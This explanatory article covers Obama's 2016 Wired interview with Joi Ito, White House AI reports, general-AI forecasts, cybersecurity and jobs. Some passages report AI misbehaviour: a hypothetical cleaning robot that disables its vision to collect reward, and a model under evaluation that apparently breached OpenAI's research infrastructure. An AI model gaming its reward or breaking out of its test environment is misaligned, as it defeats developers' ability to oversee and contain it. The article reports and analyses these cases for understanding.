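# Barack Obama's 2016 Wired interview with Joi Ito on general AI and jobs

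## What was the interview, and why did it take place?

In 2016 President Barack Obama discussed artificial intelligence (AI) at the White House with Joi Ito, director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Scott Dadich, editor-in-chief of the technology magazine Wired, moderated. Wired published the conversation online on October 12, 2016, as part of its November issue, which Obama guest-edited. The topics included cybersecurity, self-driving cars and Star Trek, but AI came up throughout. Futurism, in *Obama*, quoted the president as saying that AI built for particular tasks had already spread through medicine, transportation and the distribution of electricity, and that it could bring prosperity but might also widen inequality and hold down wages. The interview quotations below come from MIT and several news outlets, which reprinted long passages.

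### How the conversation came about

The plan for the magazine issue came before the interview. According to Dadich's account in Roush (2016), *How Wired was guest edited by President Obama*, one of Obama's advisers approached him in the spring of 2016 about working with Wired. Dadich wanted something larger than a question-and-answer piece, so he went to Washington to offer Obama the whole November edition, which did eventually include a long question-and-answer piece. The president's team brought pages of ideas, many about large problems such as climate change, the exploration of Mars and personalized medicine, and the two sides settled on "frontiers" as the theme.

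Wired announced on August 30 that Obama would guest-edit its November issue. *Obama to guest-edit issue of Wired magazine* (AFP, 2016) reported that, according to Wired, he would be the first sitting president to guest-edit a magazine. The announcement, quoted in *Obama to guest edit November issue of Wired* (Roush, 2016), divided the issue's theme into personal, local, national, international and "final" frontiers, and listed AI with space travel among the "final" ones.

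Obama chose Ito for the exchange on AI when he agreed to edit the issue, according to the MIT News article *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence with Media Lab Director Joi Ito*. The article included a photograph of the three men in the Roosevelt Room, a meeting room in the West Wing. Ito led a laboratory that works between established disciplines, which suited a conversation about ethics and government as much as engineering.

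The date of the interview is less certain than the place. Futurism, writing on the day of a White House conference in mid-October, dated it to "last August", which must mean August 2016, since Dadich and the White House had only begun talking that spring. Other outlets treated the publication date as the interview date. The Basic Income Earth Network, which follows the debate on regular cash payments to everyone, called it "an October 12 interview". August is more plausible, because a magazine is unlikely to record, edit and publish a long conversation within a day. Official records do not settle the date. The president's diary in the Public Papers of the Presidents lists no Wired interview in August, although it does list interviews with the Golf Channel and CNN. Obama was also on vacation in Massachusetts from August 6 to 21, so an August interview in the Roosevelt Room would have to fall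 in the first days of the month or after the family's return.

### The White House's work on AI in 2016

By then the administration had been working on AI for several months. In May 2016 the White House announced a series of public workshops and a new Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, the legal blog Inside Privacy reported. The subcommittee was part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. Twenty departments and agencies were represented on it, including the Department of Labor, NASA and the Central Intelligence Agency. Its job was to follow AI's progress in government and industry and advise on policy.

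The May announcement covered four workshops. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) added a fifth, in Palo Alto, and ran each one with partners:

| Date in 2016 | City | Subject | OSTP's partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| June 7 | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
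| June 23 | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| June 28 | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| July 7 | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person. In June the office also asked the public for written comments on how the country should prepare for AI, and received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profits and companies. Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials running the initiative, released all of them on September 6 and announced another AI event for October.

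The subcommittee drew on this material for the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the U.S. chief technology officer, signed the report's cover letter, which is dated October 12, the day the interview went online. The White House released a plan for federally funded AI research alongside the report, as Inside Privacy noted. In December, it released a second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016).

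On October 13 Obama traveled to Pittsburgh for the White House Frontiers Conference, a one-day meeting hosted by the White House, the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Campus Technology's *President Obama Talks AI, Space Exploration and More at Carnegie Mellon U* (2016) gave the expected attendance as more than 700. The conference took its theme from Wired, and its program included topics from the magazine's November issue. Wired had grouped AI with the journey to Mars, but the White House treated it as a domestic matter. The program, which appears in the University of Pittsburgh's *President Obama to Host White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh*, listed AI under "national frontiers" with data science, automation and robotics, and gave space exploration its own heading.

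The interview took place because Wired wanted to work with a president who liked technology, and because the administration was trying to get its AI policy on paper before Obama left office on January 20, 2017. Some of the same people were involved in both projects. When Ito told MIT News that the president had an "amazing team", the officials mentioned were Smith and two deputies, one of them Ed Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who co-chaired the subcommittee.

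### General AI, specialized AI and machine learning

Dadich opened by asking when Obama knew that the age of AI had arrived. Obama replied that AI "has been seeping into our lives in all sorts of ways" without people noticing, because popular culture had shaped their idea of it. In passages that Crosbie reprinted in *Obama Reassures USA*, Obama then distinguished "generalized AI", the AI of science fiction in which computers become smarter than people, from "specialized AI", the use of algorithms and computers "to figure out increasingly complex tasks".

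The October report makes the same distinction under slightly different names. General AI is a hypothetical future system whose behavior appears at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of mental tasks. The National Science and Technology Council did not expect one for decades. Specialized AI, which the Council called Narrow AI, handles one kind of task, such as translating text, playing strategic games, driving a car or recognizing what is in a photograph. In 2016 each of these tasks needed its own methods, so a program that played Go well could not translate a sentence. The Council thought it infeasible to extend any single narrow solution to general intelligence.

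Obama blamed this inattention on films and novels. The Council also offered an explanation, which was that people tend to think a problem requires AI until somebody solves it, and then see the solution as ordinary data processing. Trip planning, shopping recommendations and targeted advertising all ran on specialized AI in 2016, though few of their users would have called them AI.

Most of the recent progress came from machine learning. In an older approach, the expert system, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into software. In machine learning, the programmer gives the computer data and has it find a rule that fits. Suppose a company wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. It collects past log-in attempts, labels each one as fraudulent or genuine, and sets some aside for testing. It then chooses a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters.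 Next it defines an objective function, a score that rises when the model's answers match the labels and when the rule stays simple. Training means adjusting the parameters to raise that score. Since a model may have millions of parameters, no computer can try every combination, so programmers need good search methods. The company then runs the trained model on the examples it set aside. If the model does well there too, it has probably learned something general about fraud rather than just memorized the training examples.

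Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most of the excitement about AI in 2016, stacks many layers of simple units. In image recognition, the first layer detects simple patterns, and each later layer combines the patterns from the layer before it into more complex ones. Some systems have more than a hundred layers. The results surprised even specialists. On a well-known test of classifying photographs by their contents, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015. People get about 5 percent wrong on the same measure.

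By that figure, machines were better than people at one test, but they were still far from seeing as people do. Researchers could construct images that looked like random noise to a person but that a trained model would label, with high confidence, as a particular object. Engineers also usually could not explain plainly why a model worked. They could inspect every parameter, but there were too many for them to learn much from doing so.

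### Ito's argument: whose values?

Ito's main concern was closely related to this difficulty of predicting what a trained system will do. Ito called 2016 the year AI "becomes more than just a computer science problem" and said everyone needed to understand why its behavior matters. The question, as Futurism printed it, was "how do we build societal values into AI?" Ito told MIT News that the Media Lab served as "connective tissue" between computer scientists and the social scientists, lawyers and philosophers who would have to help answer it. Ito also said that academics with government help would once have led such research, but businesses now owned most of the billion-dollar laboratories.

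The Media Lab favored what it called "extended intelligence", meaning machine learning that extends human abilities, so that the person stays part of the system. The October report gives an example, although the Council used the older phrase "intelligence augmentation". In a study of lymph node images, an AI system judging whether cells were cancerous had an error rate of 7.5 percent and a human pathologist 3.5 percent. Together they reduced it to 0.5 percent, presumably because they tended to make mistakes on different images.

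According to a paraphrase in SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial ‘white male’ intelligence*, Ito asked whose values would be built into AI, and then whether they would be those of middle-class white American men. Obama gave the example of a self-driving car that can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger. "It's a moral decision, and who's setting up those rules?" he said.

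Boston magazine's *President Obama Sat Down with MIT's Joi Ito for Wired* has the longest extract of Ito's remarks about the people building AI. Ito said that a "predominately male gang of kids, mostly white" was building the core computer science of AI, and that they were more at ease talking to computers than to human beings. Many of them, he said, felt that if they could only build general AI, nobody would need to worry about "the messy stuff like politics and society", because the machines would work it out. He expected the remark to upset some students at MIT.

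In the same conversation, Ito said that many thinkers at MIT may be on the autism spectrum and that science needs such variation to advance. Obama agreed, and called "the kinks" part of what makes people human. Ito's worry about who was building AI was not a complaint about unusual minds, and it is consistent with his remark about variation if he meant that one kind of person was doing nearly all of the building.

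The National Science and Technology Council had figures to support the description of the field as mostly male. Women made up 18 percent of computer science graduates, down from a peak of 37 percent in 1984, and 13.7 percent of participants at the 2015 Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the field's largest. Textio, a company that analyzes the language of job advertisements, examined 78,768 engineering listings and found that those for software engineers in machine intelligence leaned toward men more than twice as strongly as those in any other sector. The evidence on race was weaker. The Council called African Americans, Hispanics and other minorities "severely underrepresented" in the field but gave no percentages, and it acknowledged that nobody reported consistent demographic data on the AI workforce. Ito was reporting an impression of colleagues and students when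 he described the belief that general AI would do away with politics, and no survey in the October report addresses it.

The Council admitted that research lagged on whether a more varied workforce would build better systems, but one of its own examples supports Ito's view. A photo-captioning program had labeled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla," although it had tested as accurate on a high percentage of all photos. The Council thought that closer testing on human faces, with people on hand who could recognize an unacceptable result, might have prevented the error.

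Another case is harder to blame on the builders. The researcher Moritz Hardt imagined a model that learns to tell real names from fake ones, partly by treating a first name that appears only once in the data as more likely to be fake. The rule works across the whole population. But members of a small ethnic group with its own naming traditions will have rare names simply because the group is small, so the model will reject more of their real names. Nobody in the example is prejudiced, and the data represent the population correctly. The problem would arise whoever wrote the code, though a more varied team might catch it sooner.

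## How far off did Obama think general AI was, and which dangers came first?

Ito described engineers who hoped that general AI would take care of politics. Obama did not expect general AI soon. The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* quotes him describing the science-fiction version, in which computers become smarter than people, decide that people are "not all that useful", and either drug them or keep them in a simulated world, as in *The Matrix*. After talking to "my top science advisers", he believed that "we're still a reasonably long way away from that".

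Obama gave no date in the remark, and it is not entirely clear what "that" refers to. It seems to mean machines that surpass people and turn on them, which goes well beyond the October report's definition of general AI. Someone could expect a machine as capable as a person within fifteen years and still think a Matrix-like scenario is a long way off. Obama still thought the scenario worth considering because it raises questions about choice and free will that already matter for specialized AI.

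### The forecast behind the remark

In the cover letter to the October report, Smith and Holdren, the president's science adviser, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The National Science and Technology Council wrote in the body of the report that general AI would not arrive for "at least decades", and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts. Its main reason was that researchers had tried for many decades to reach general AI by extending narrow systems and had made little progress.

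The Council's footnotes show less agreement, with expert estimates of when general AI would arrive ranging from 2030 to centuries away. In a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which the Council cited, 80 percent believed that general AI would come eventually, and half saw at least a 50 percent chance of it by 2040.

That is only four years after the cover letter's window ends. Suppose a researcher in 2016 gave general AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, spread evenly over the 24 years. The chance by 2036 would then be about 42 percent, which is too high to call very unlikely. The chance need not be spread evenly, but the two estimates are compatible only if most of it falls in the last four years.

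The Council must therefore have discounted the survey, and it had reason to. One review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most forecasters put general AI about 20 years ahead, whenever they were writing. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took four decades. The Council also cited a large review of technology forecasts, which found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That counts against a confident forecast for 2036 as much as against the survey. Forecasters had mostly predicted advances too early, which favors the Council's view a little.

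### Three signs that general AI is approaching

At the 2016 workshops, officials asked researchers how the government would know general AI was coming. The answers fell into three groups, each with its own view of how general AI would be developed.

Some researchers expected narrow systems to take on gradually broader and less structured work. The milestone they had in mind was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. The best evidence on breadth in 2026 concerns work done on a computer, and it comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. In the method set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes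 and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A higher standard of reliability gives a much shorter horizon. According to the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and only 25 minutes for 80 percent.

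In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR's original chart had shown the time horizon doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

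Statisticians have found problems with the time-horizon scale, but not with the upward trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes could then be anywhere from about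 one hour to more than five.

So the first sign has largely appeared for software work. The housecleaning robot is another matter, and METR's tasks have no bearing on it.

The second group of researchers expected separate methods to merge. A milestone would be a single method that handles applications that used to need several. This sign has appeared most plainly, because one kind of system, the large language model, now translates, writes code, does mathematics and answers questions about photographs, tasks that each needed their own methods in 2016. Developers first train the model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Language models began as something like a narrow solution to the problem of predicting the next word and have generalized a long way, which the Council had thought infeasible.

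The last group looked to particular technical breakthroughs, especially transfer learning, in which learning one task helps a model with others. In the Council's example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish would learn much faster to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Chatbots can now do all of these, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks because developers train them on text in all of those languages.

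A harder test is whether skill at tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly sped up on several measures around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. METR's update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

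### Forecasts ten years on

The cover letter's forecast runs to October 2036, so it is not yet settled. General AI in the Council's sense has not arrived if models cannot yet design a test that METR's staff would use. But the reasoning behind the forecast has held up less well than the forecast itself, because the Council expected little from extending narrow systems, and most of the progress since then has come from doing roughly that.

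Much of the argument in late 2026 is about whether AI will speed up its own development. In 2016 the Council called this idea an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a still better one, until machines are far ahead of people. It doubted that this was likely or even possible, and thought machines might equally keep improving gradually after passing human level.

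METR has since examined the early stages of such a process at the AI company Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the gain. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, concluded that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away.

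In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the findings as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research fully, but as weaker evidence that progress would then run away. Runaway progress requires each round of improvement to produce another at least as large. More capable models supply more research labor, but experiments also need computing power, and a shortage of it could slow the loop. A doubling in speed without such a bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic views about it, but the bottleneck could still come later. Davidson considered an explosion "far from inevitable".

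Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputed extrapolations from METR's chart using data OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as the tasks AI managed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, the ratios were over 100. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and Naam found the gap widening. Because the comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, it is better evidence against the forecasters than against METR. It does not refute the trend, but it makes it very doubtful that a model that can finish a test task of a given length can also do that much of somebody's job.

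None of these writers dates general AI exactly as the Council defined it, but the Council's view that it was "very unlikely" before 2036 now looks overconfident. Obama's "reasonably long way" is too vague to be proven wrong as clearly, though if Mowshowitz is right, eleven years was not very long.

### Should fear of superintelligence have changed policy?

In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council argued that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the worries were justified, which seemed to make the date of general AI's arrival unimportant.

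The reasoning holds if the same action is best in both cases, because the odds then do not matter. To support that premise, the Council argued that the best way to prepare for remote dangers is to deal with the milder ones already in view, such as failures of security, privacy and safety, while funding research on the remote ones.

The report takes a supporting example from the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and others. Engineers reward a cleaning robot when it sees no mess, and the robot finds that it can earn the reward by switching off its vision. An engineer who learns to prevent this has built a better cleaning robot, whatever happens later, and has also learned something about controlling a far more capable machine that pursues a badly chosen goal.

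But people who agree on the kind of policy can still disagree on the amount. A government that thought superintelligence likely within fifteen years would spend much more on control research than one that thought it a fantasy, even if both spent something. Some policies also make sense only if the fears are justified, such as delaying the most capable systems until their developers can show that they control them. The delay might be the most valuable policy available if the danger is real, but otherwise it would sacrifice medical and economic gains for nothing.

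Such a policy hardly mattered in 2016, because no system was worth delaying. That made the Council's argument reasonable at the time, but it also means the argument relied on the forecast after all. The qualification "near-to-medium term" is safe only while general AI is further off than that. By November 2026 Mowshowitz was listing "We could stop the labs" among the options. Anyone persuaded by Naam's figures has much less reason to support that. Their views now lead to different policies because they disagree about the date, which the Council had argued would not happen.

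The Council recommended that the subcommittee watch for milestones that would show when the Council's advice was out of date, and that industry tell the government when one was near. It also warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the problem. Anthropic gave METR unusual access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

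### Attackers before machines

According to Futurism, Obama's directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted the team to worry instead about hostile governments or groups using AI to break into systems. "Yet" suggests he still saw machine takeover as a possible later concern. Nextgov's *Obama Discusses His Artificial Intelligence Fears* reports that he expected the vulnerability of many systems to be "coming around pretty quick".

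Obama said this threat was "not conceptually different" from existing cybersecurity work. An attacker looks for a flaw, uses it to get in, and then steals or damages something. AI can make the search faster and easier, but the defender still has to remove flaws, notice intrusions and limit the harm. The defender has to get better at this, though, since attackers with AI "are going to be a lot better now".

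Obama's most alarming example was an AI "tasked with stealing US nuclear codes", which he was preparing for, according to a Wired news story excerpted by the security news site OODA Loop. Such an AI would have to be very good at the one job somebody gave it, but it would not need general intelligence or any wish to rule the world.

Obama looked to medicine for a model of defense. In a passage reprinted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (Schneier, 2016), he said that people usually picture security as "armor or walls". Walls work against tanks but are less useful against a worm, a program that spreads by itself and needs only one weak machine to get in. Obama compared this threat to an airborne flu, which walls can't keep out of a country. Governments instead build public health systems around the world, set triggers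 that flag a new disease early, and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Obama thought the same approach could help with cybersecurity and "the AI threats".

For computers, the equivalent of surveillance is monitoring networks for odd behavior and sharing warnings. The equivalent of a vaccine is a patch, a software correction that every machine with the flaw must install. Defenders who follow this model expect some infections and try to keep them small. That suits hospitals and offices better than the nuclear codes, where even one successful attack would be too many and a wall is still useful. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out another drawback, that security services can attack the society they should protect, as an overactive immune system attacks the body.

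The government had already tried to automate part of cyber defense. On August 4, 2016, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which autonomous systems competed to find, assess and patch software flaws before an adversary could exploit them. The National Science and Technology Council saw the results as a sign of AI's potential for defense, but expected AI to help attackers too. Attack and defense involve most of the same work, because a flaw must be found before it can be fixed or exploited.

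Securing a system took a lot of experts' time in 2016. The Council expected that if AI could do some of that work, strong protection might reach many more systems at a much lower cost. AI systems would also need protection from people trying to tamper with their data or stop them from working. Both points fit Obama's comparison with ordinary cybersecurity, because both involve keeping outsiders from breaking in.

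The comparison works less well where no hostile person is involved. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) links to OpenAI's account of a breach of its research infrastructure during evaluations that July. OpenAI had filed the account under misalignment, meaning AI behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions, which suggests that the intruder was a model being tested and not an outside hacker.

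Obama's directive distinguished hostile actors using machines from machines acting on their own, and put off the second worry. A break-in by a model under test falls between the two, because no hostile actor sent the model and it is nowhere near taking over the world. Little changes for the owner of the attacked system, since the flaw, the alarm and the patch are the same whoever sent the intruder. But the developer has to contain its own product, and threats of prosecution or retaliation do not restrain a model as they might a criminal or a hostile government. The closer medical comparison is a laboratory leak. Amodei, whose hypothetical cleaning robot went wrong without any enemy involved, spoke at the White House's safety workshop in June 2016 and now runs Anthropic.

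## What did Obama say about jobs and universal basic income?

Obama brought up jobs himself, after the conversation had covered regulation, research funding and cybersecurity. In the passages that the Basic Income Earth Network reprinted, he said that "most people aren't spending a lot of time right now worrying about singularity", the point at which machines would surpass human intelligence. He said they were worrying instead about whether a machine would take their job.

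Obama began by saying that societies had absorbed new technologies before, that people had found new kinds of work, and that living standards had generally risen. CNNMoney's *Obama warns of the danger of AI wiping out jobs* quoted Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Etzioni agreed that people had survived the Industrial Revolution, but said that millions had suffered great hardship and that this change could be faster. Obama did not think the history was conclusive either. He feared that low-wage, low-skill workers would become "more and more redundant", and added that "their jobs may not be replaced, but wages are suppressed".

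A machine can lower people's pay without taking their jobs. If self-driving trucks put drivers out of work, the drivers will look for other jobs that need similar training, perhaps in warehouses, and the added competition will let employers pay warehouse workers less. In the December report, the White House warned of this pressure on wages even in occupations that have little to do with driving. The savings go to the owners of the trucks and the software, so a country could produce more than ever while, as Obama put it, more of the gains went to "a small group at the top". He concluded that the "social compact", the shared rules on work, pay and public support, would have to accommodate the new technologies, and asked how people would have a living income.

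### Ito raises universal basic income

Ito then mentioned universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone regardless of income. He seemed more interested in people's sense of purpose than in poverty. He suggested academia and the arts as models for displaced workers, because people there "have a purpose that isn't tied directly to money", and said he saw many smart people in academia without money.

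Obama neither endorsed nor rejected UBI. He questioned whether it was "the right model" and whether a broad base of people would accept it, and called this "a debate that we'll be having over the next 10 or 20 years".

Obama agreed with Ito that AI would displace more than low-skill service jobs. High-skill jobs were also at risk if they were "repeatable". By that test, years of education don't protect a worker, because a job can take a long time to learn and still consist largely of applying the same procedures to new documents.

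Obama then called it "indisputable" that, as computers do more of the work, the link between "how much you work and how much you make" weakens. Most people receive their share of what the economy produces as wages. If output grows but depends less on human labor, a smaller part of it may go to wages.

Obama's own economists were less sure. The White House wrote in its December report that productivity and wages had been strongly related historically and across countries, and that the most plausible result of more AI was higher wages and more leisure for a wide range of workers. Some of the report's figures do support Obama's worry, though "indisputable" was too strong. The share of income going to the bottom 90 percent of American households had fallen from two-thirds in the late 1970s to about half, and labor's share of national output had been shrinking since about 2000, apart from a small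 recent recovery. But inequality had risen less in other rich countries with similar technology, so policy must explain part of the trend.

Obama argued that if pay no longer follows work closely, society has to reconsider what it pays for. He said teachers were underpaid even though teaching was "a really hard thing for a computer to do well", and he also named nurses, caregivers, parents who stay at home and artists. A job that is hard to automate can still be badly paid, and pay for care work could even fall if displaced workers crowded into it. Obama may have seen this, because he spoke of what "we are collectively willing to pay for", which suggests a decision by voters and taxpayers. Parents who stay at home have no employer to raise their pay, so a higher income would have to come from some kind of public payment. Supporters of UBI often make the same argument about unpaid work.

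### What he said about UBI before and after

In a June 2016 interview, reprinted in part by the Basic Income Earth Network, Bloomberg Businessweek reporters suggested to Obama that globalization would soon threaten service jobs and asked whether protecting wages would require something like a universal basic income (UBI). Obama did not mention UBI in his reply. He said automation and globalization would force the country to "examine the social compact", as it had during and after the Great Depression, and that the 40-hour week, the minimum wage and child labor laws would need updating. He talked at length about self-driving cars, which he said could save lives and cut pollution but would meet "deep resistance" unless somebody thought about where the drivers would go.

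Chris Weller of Tech Insider thought Obama was leaning toward UBI, while Karl Widerquist, co-chair of the Basic Income Earth Network, thought he wanted the support of UBI's advocates without endorsing their policy. Widerquist called the end of the answer "masterfully unclear", and his reading fits the text better. Obama did go a little further in the Wired interview, where he at least named the policy and treated it as a serious option. Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate to succeed him, had said in June that she was "not ready to go there".

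He went further again on July 17, 2018, in the Nelson Mandela Foundation's annual lecture in South Africa. According to the CBS News transcript, he said AI would make it harder to give everybody meaningful work, so countries would have to "consider new ways of thinking about these problems, like a universal income". He listed it alongside a review of the workweek, retraining and entrepreneurship. The Week reported that he had "endorsed" the idea, which is stronger than "consider". Just before listing these options, he said that a job provides dignity, structure and a sense of purpose as well as money. Ito had hoped people could find purpose apart from pay. If Obama was right that many find it in their jobs, a monthly payment would replace only part of what an unemployed person loses.

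### The December report's estimates

The December report cited estimates ranging from 9 to 47 percent for the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things.

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who produced the higher figure in 2013, asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace. They then used the number of people in each occupation to estimate the share of jobs at risk. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, objected that machines take over tasks, and that each occupation combines many tasks. Suppose 100,000 people work as bookkeepers and software can do most of what a typical bookkeeper does. Counting by occupation puts all 100,000 at risk, but looking at each worker's tasks might show that most of them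 also advise clients or settle disputes, and that only 15,000 do almost nothing except routine entries. The OECD researchers counted by task and estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at risk.

Neither figure is a forecast of unemployment, because employers may be slow to adopt a technology and new jobs may appear. People can also be too reassured by the lower figure. If software takes over 70 percent of the work of ten bookkeepers, three of them can do the rest, even though none of the ten jobs was fully automatable.

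The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, used a method between the two to estimate that self-driving vehicles threatened or would substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million driving jobs. The share was 80 to 100 percent for heavy-truck drivers but only 30 to 40 percent for school bus drivers, because school buses would still need someone to look after the children.

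The White House noted that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months in normal times, while other businesses add slightly more. Spread over ten to twenty years, even the 47 percent estimate comes to 0.6 to 1.2 percent of jobs a quarter. But ordinary turnover is easier to recover from, because a cook whose restaurant closes can apply to another restaurant, while a driver whose occupation is disappearing has to start again in a different one. Studies found that displaced workers still earned at least 10 percent less ten or more years later.

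The council expected job losses to fall mainly on low-paid workers. Using Frey and Osborne's results, it found that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. The chart's axis is labeled "median probability of automation", which differs from a share of jobs, so these percentages are best read as a ranking of the pay groups by risk. OECD figures show a similar pattern by education, with 44 percent of American workers without a high school degree holding highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

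The White House proposed three strategies:

1. Invest in AI and develop it for its benefits.
2. Educate and train Americans for the jobs of the future.
3. Help workers through the transition and make sure they share in the growth.

The argument for more AI, despite the jobs it could eliminate, was that growth in American output per hour had slowed from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1 percent in the decade after 2005, which held back wages. Jason Furman, who chaired the council, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. The third strategy included a higher minimum wage, stronger unions, longer unemployment benefits in hard-hit states, and wage insurance, which would replace up to half of the pay that displaced workers lost by taking a lower-paying job.

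### The case against UBI

Obama had left the question of UBI open, but his economists rejected it. The December report reprinted part of a speech that Furman gave at the New York workshop that July, under a heading that called replacing the safety net with a UBI potentially "counterproductive". Furman expected automation to create good jobs that many workers would lack the skills for or fail to find, rather than to make most people unemployable. He argued that training and help with job searches would address that problem directly, while UBI was "premised on giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed".

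The Basic Income Earth Network noted that Jim Pugh of the Universal Income Project, a Californian advocacy group, replied that Furman's idea of UBI was too narrow. It was narrow in at least one respect, since Furman described a payment that would replace programs such as food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but a government could also add a payment on top of them. Proposing a UBI also does not require assuming that people will stop working, since recipients keep it when they take a job.

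The broader version costs much more because the government saves nothing on existing programs. Paying $1,000 a month to each of some 340 million people would cost about $4 trillion a year before any new taxes. Whether that is worth paying depends largely on how many good jobs AI leaves. The White House accepted this in principle. It speculated about an economy that needed little human labor and would have to distribute income by some means other than wages, and it said that job losses far beyond past experience would call for a stronger response.

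### Jobs and the UBI debate ten years on

Job losses on that scale have not come. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, lower than when Obama left office, although hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's December 2026 report, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The United States has well over 100 million jobs, so at the rate in that report, normal turnover would have eliminated more than 80 million jobs over those three and a half years. The AI layoffs equal about a quarter of 1 percent of that total.

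Goldman's count is only a rough guide to AI's effect, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or use AI to avoid hiring, which involves no layoffs. The clearest signs of trouble are among people trying to get their first job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reports that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson found in the summer of 2025 that AI was reducing entry-level work. Brynjolfsson has since joined Nela Richardson of the payroll company ADP to track the effect on a live dashboard. The consulting firm PwC found a slightly different problem, with much the same result for new graduates. Entry-level jobs still exist, but employers now ask for more than most beginners can offer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*).

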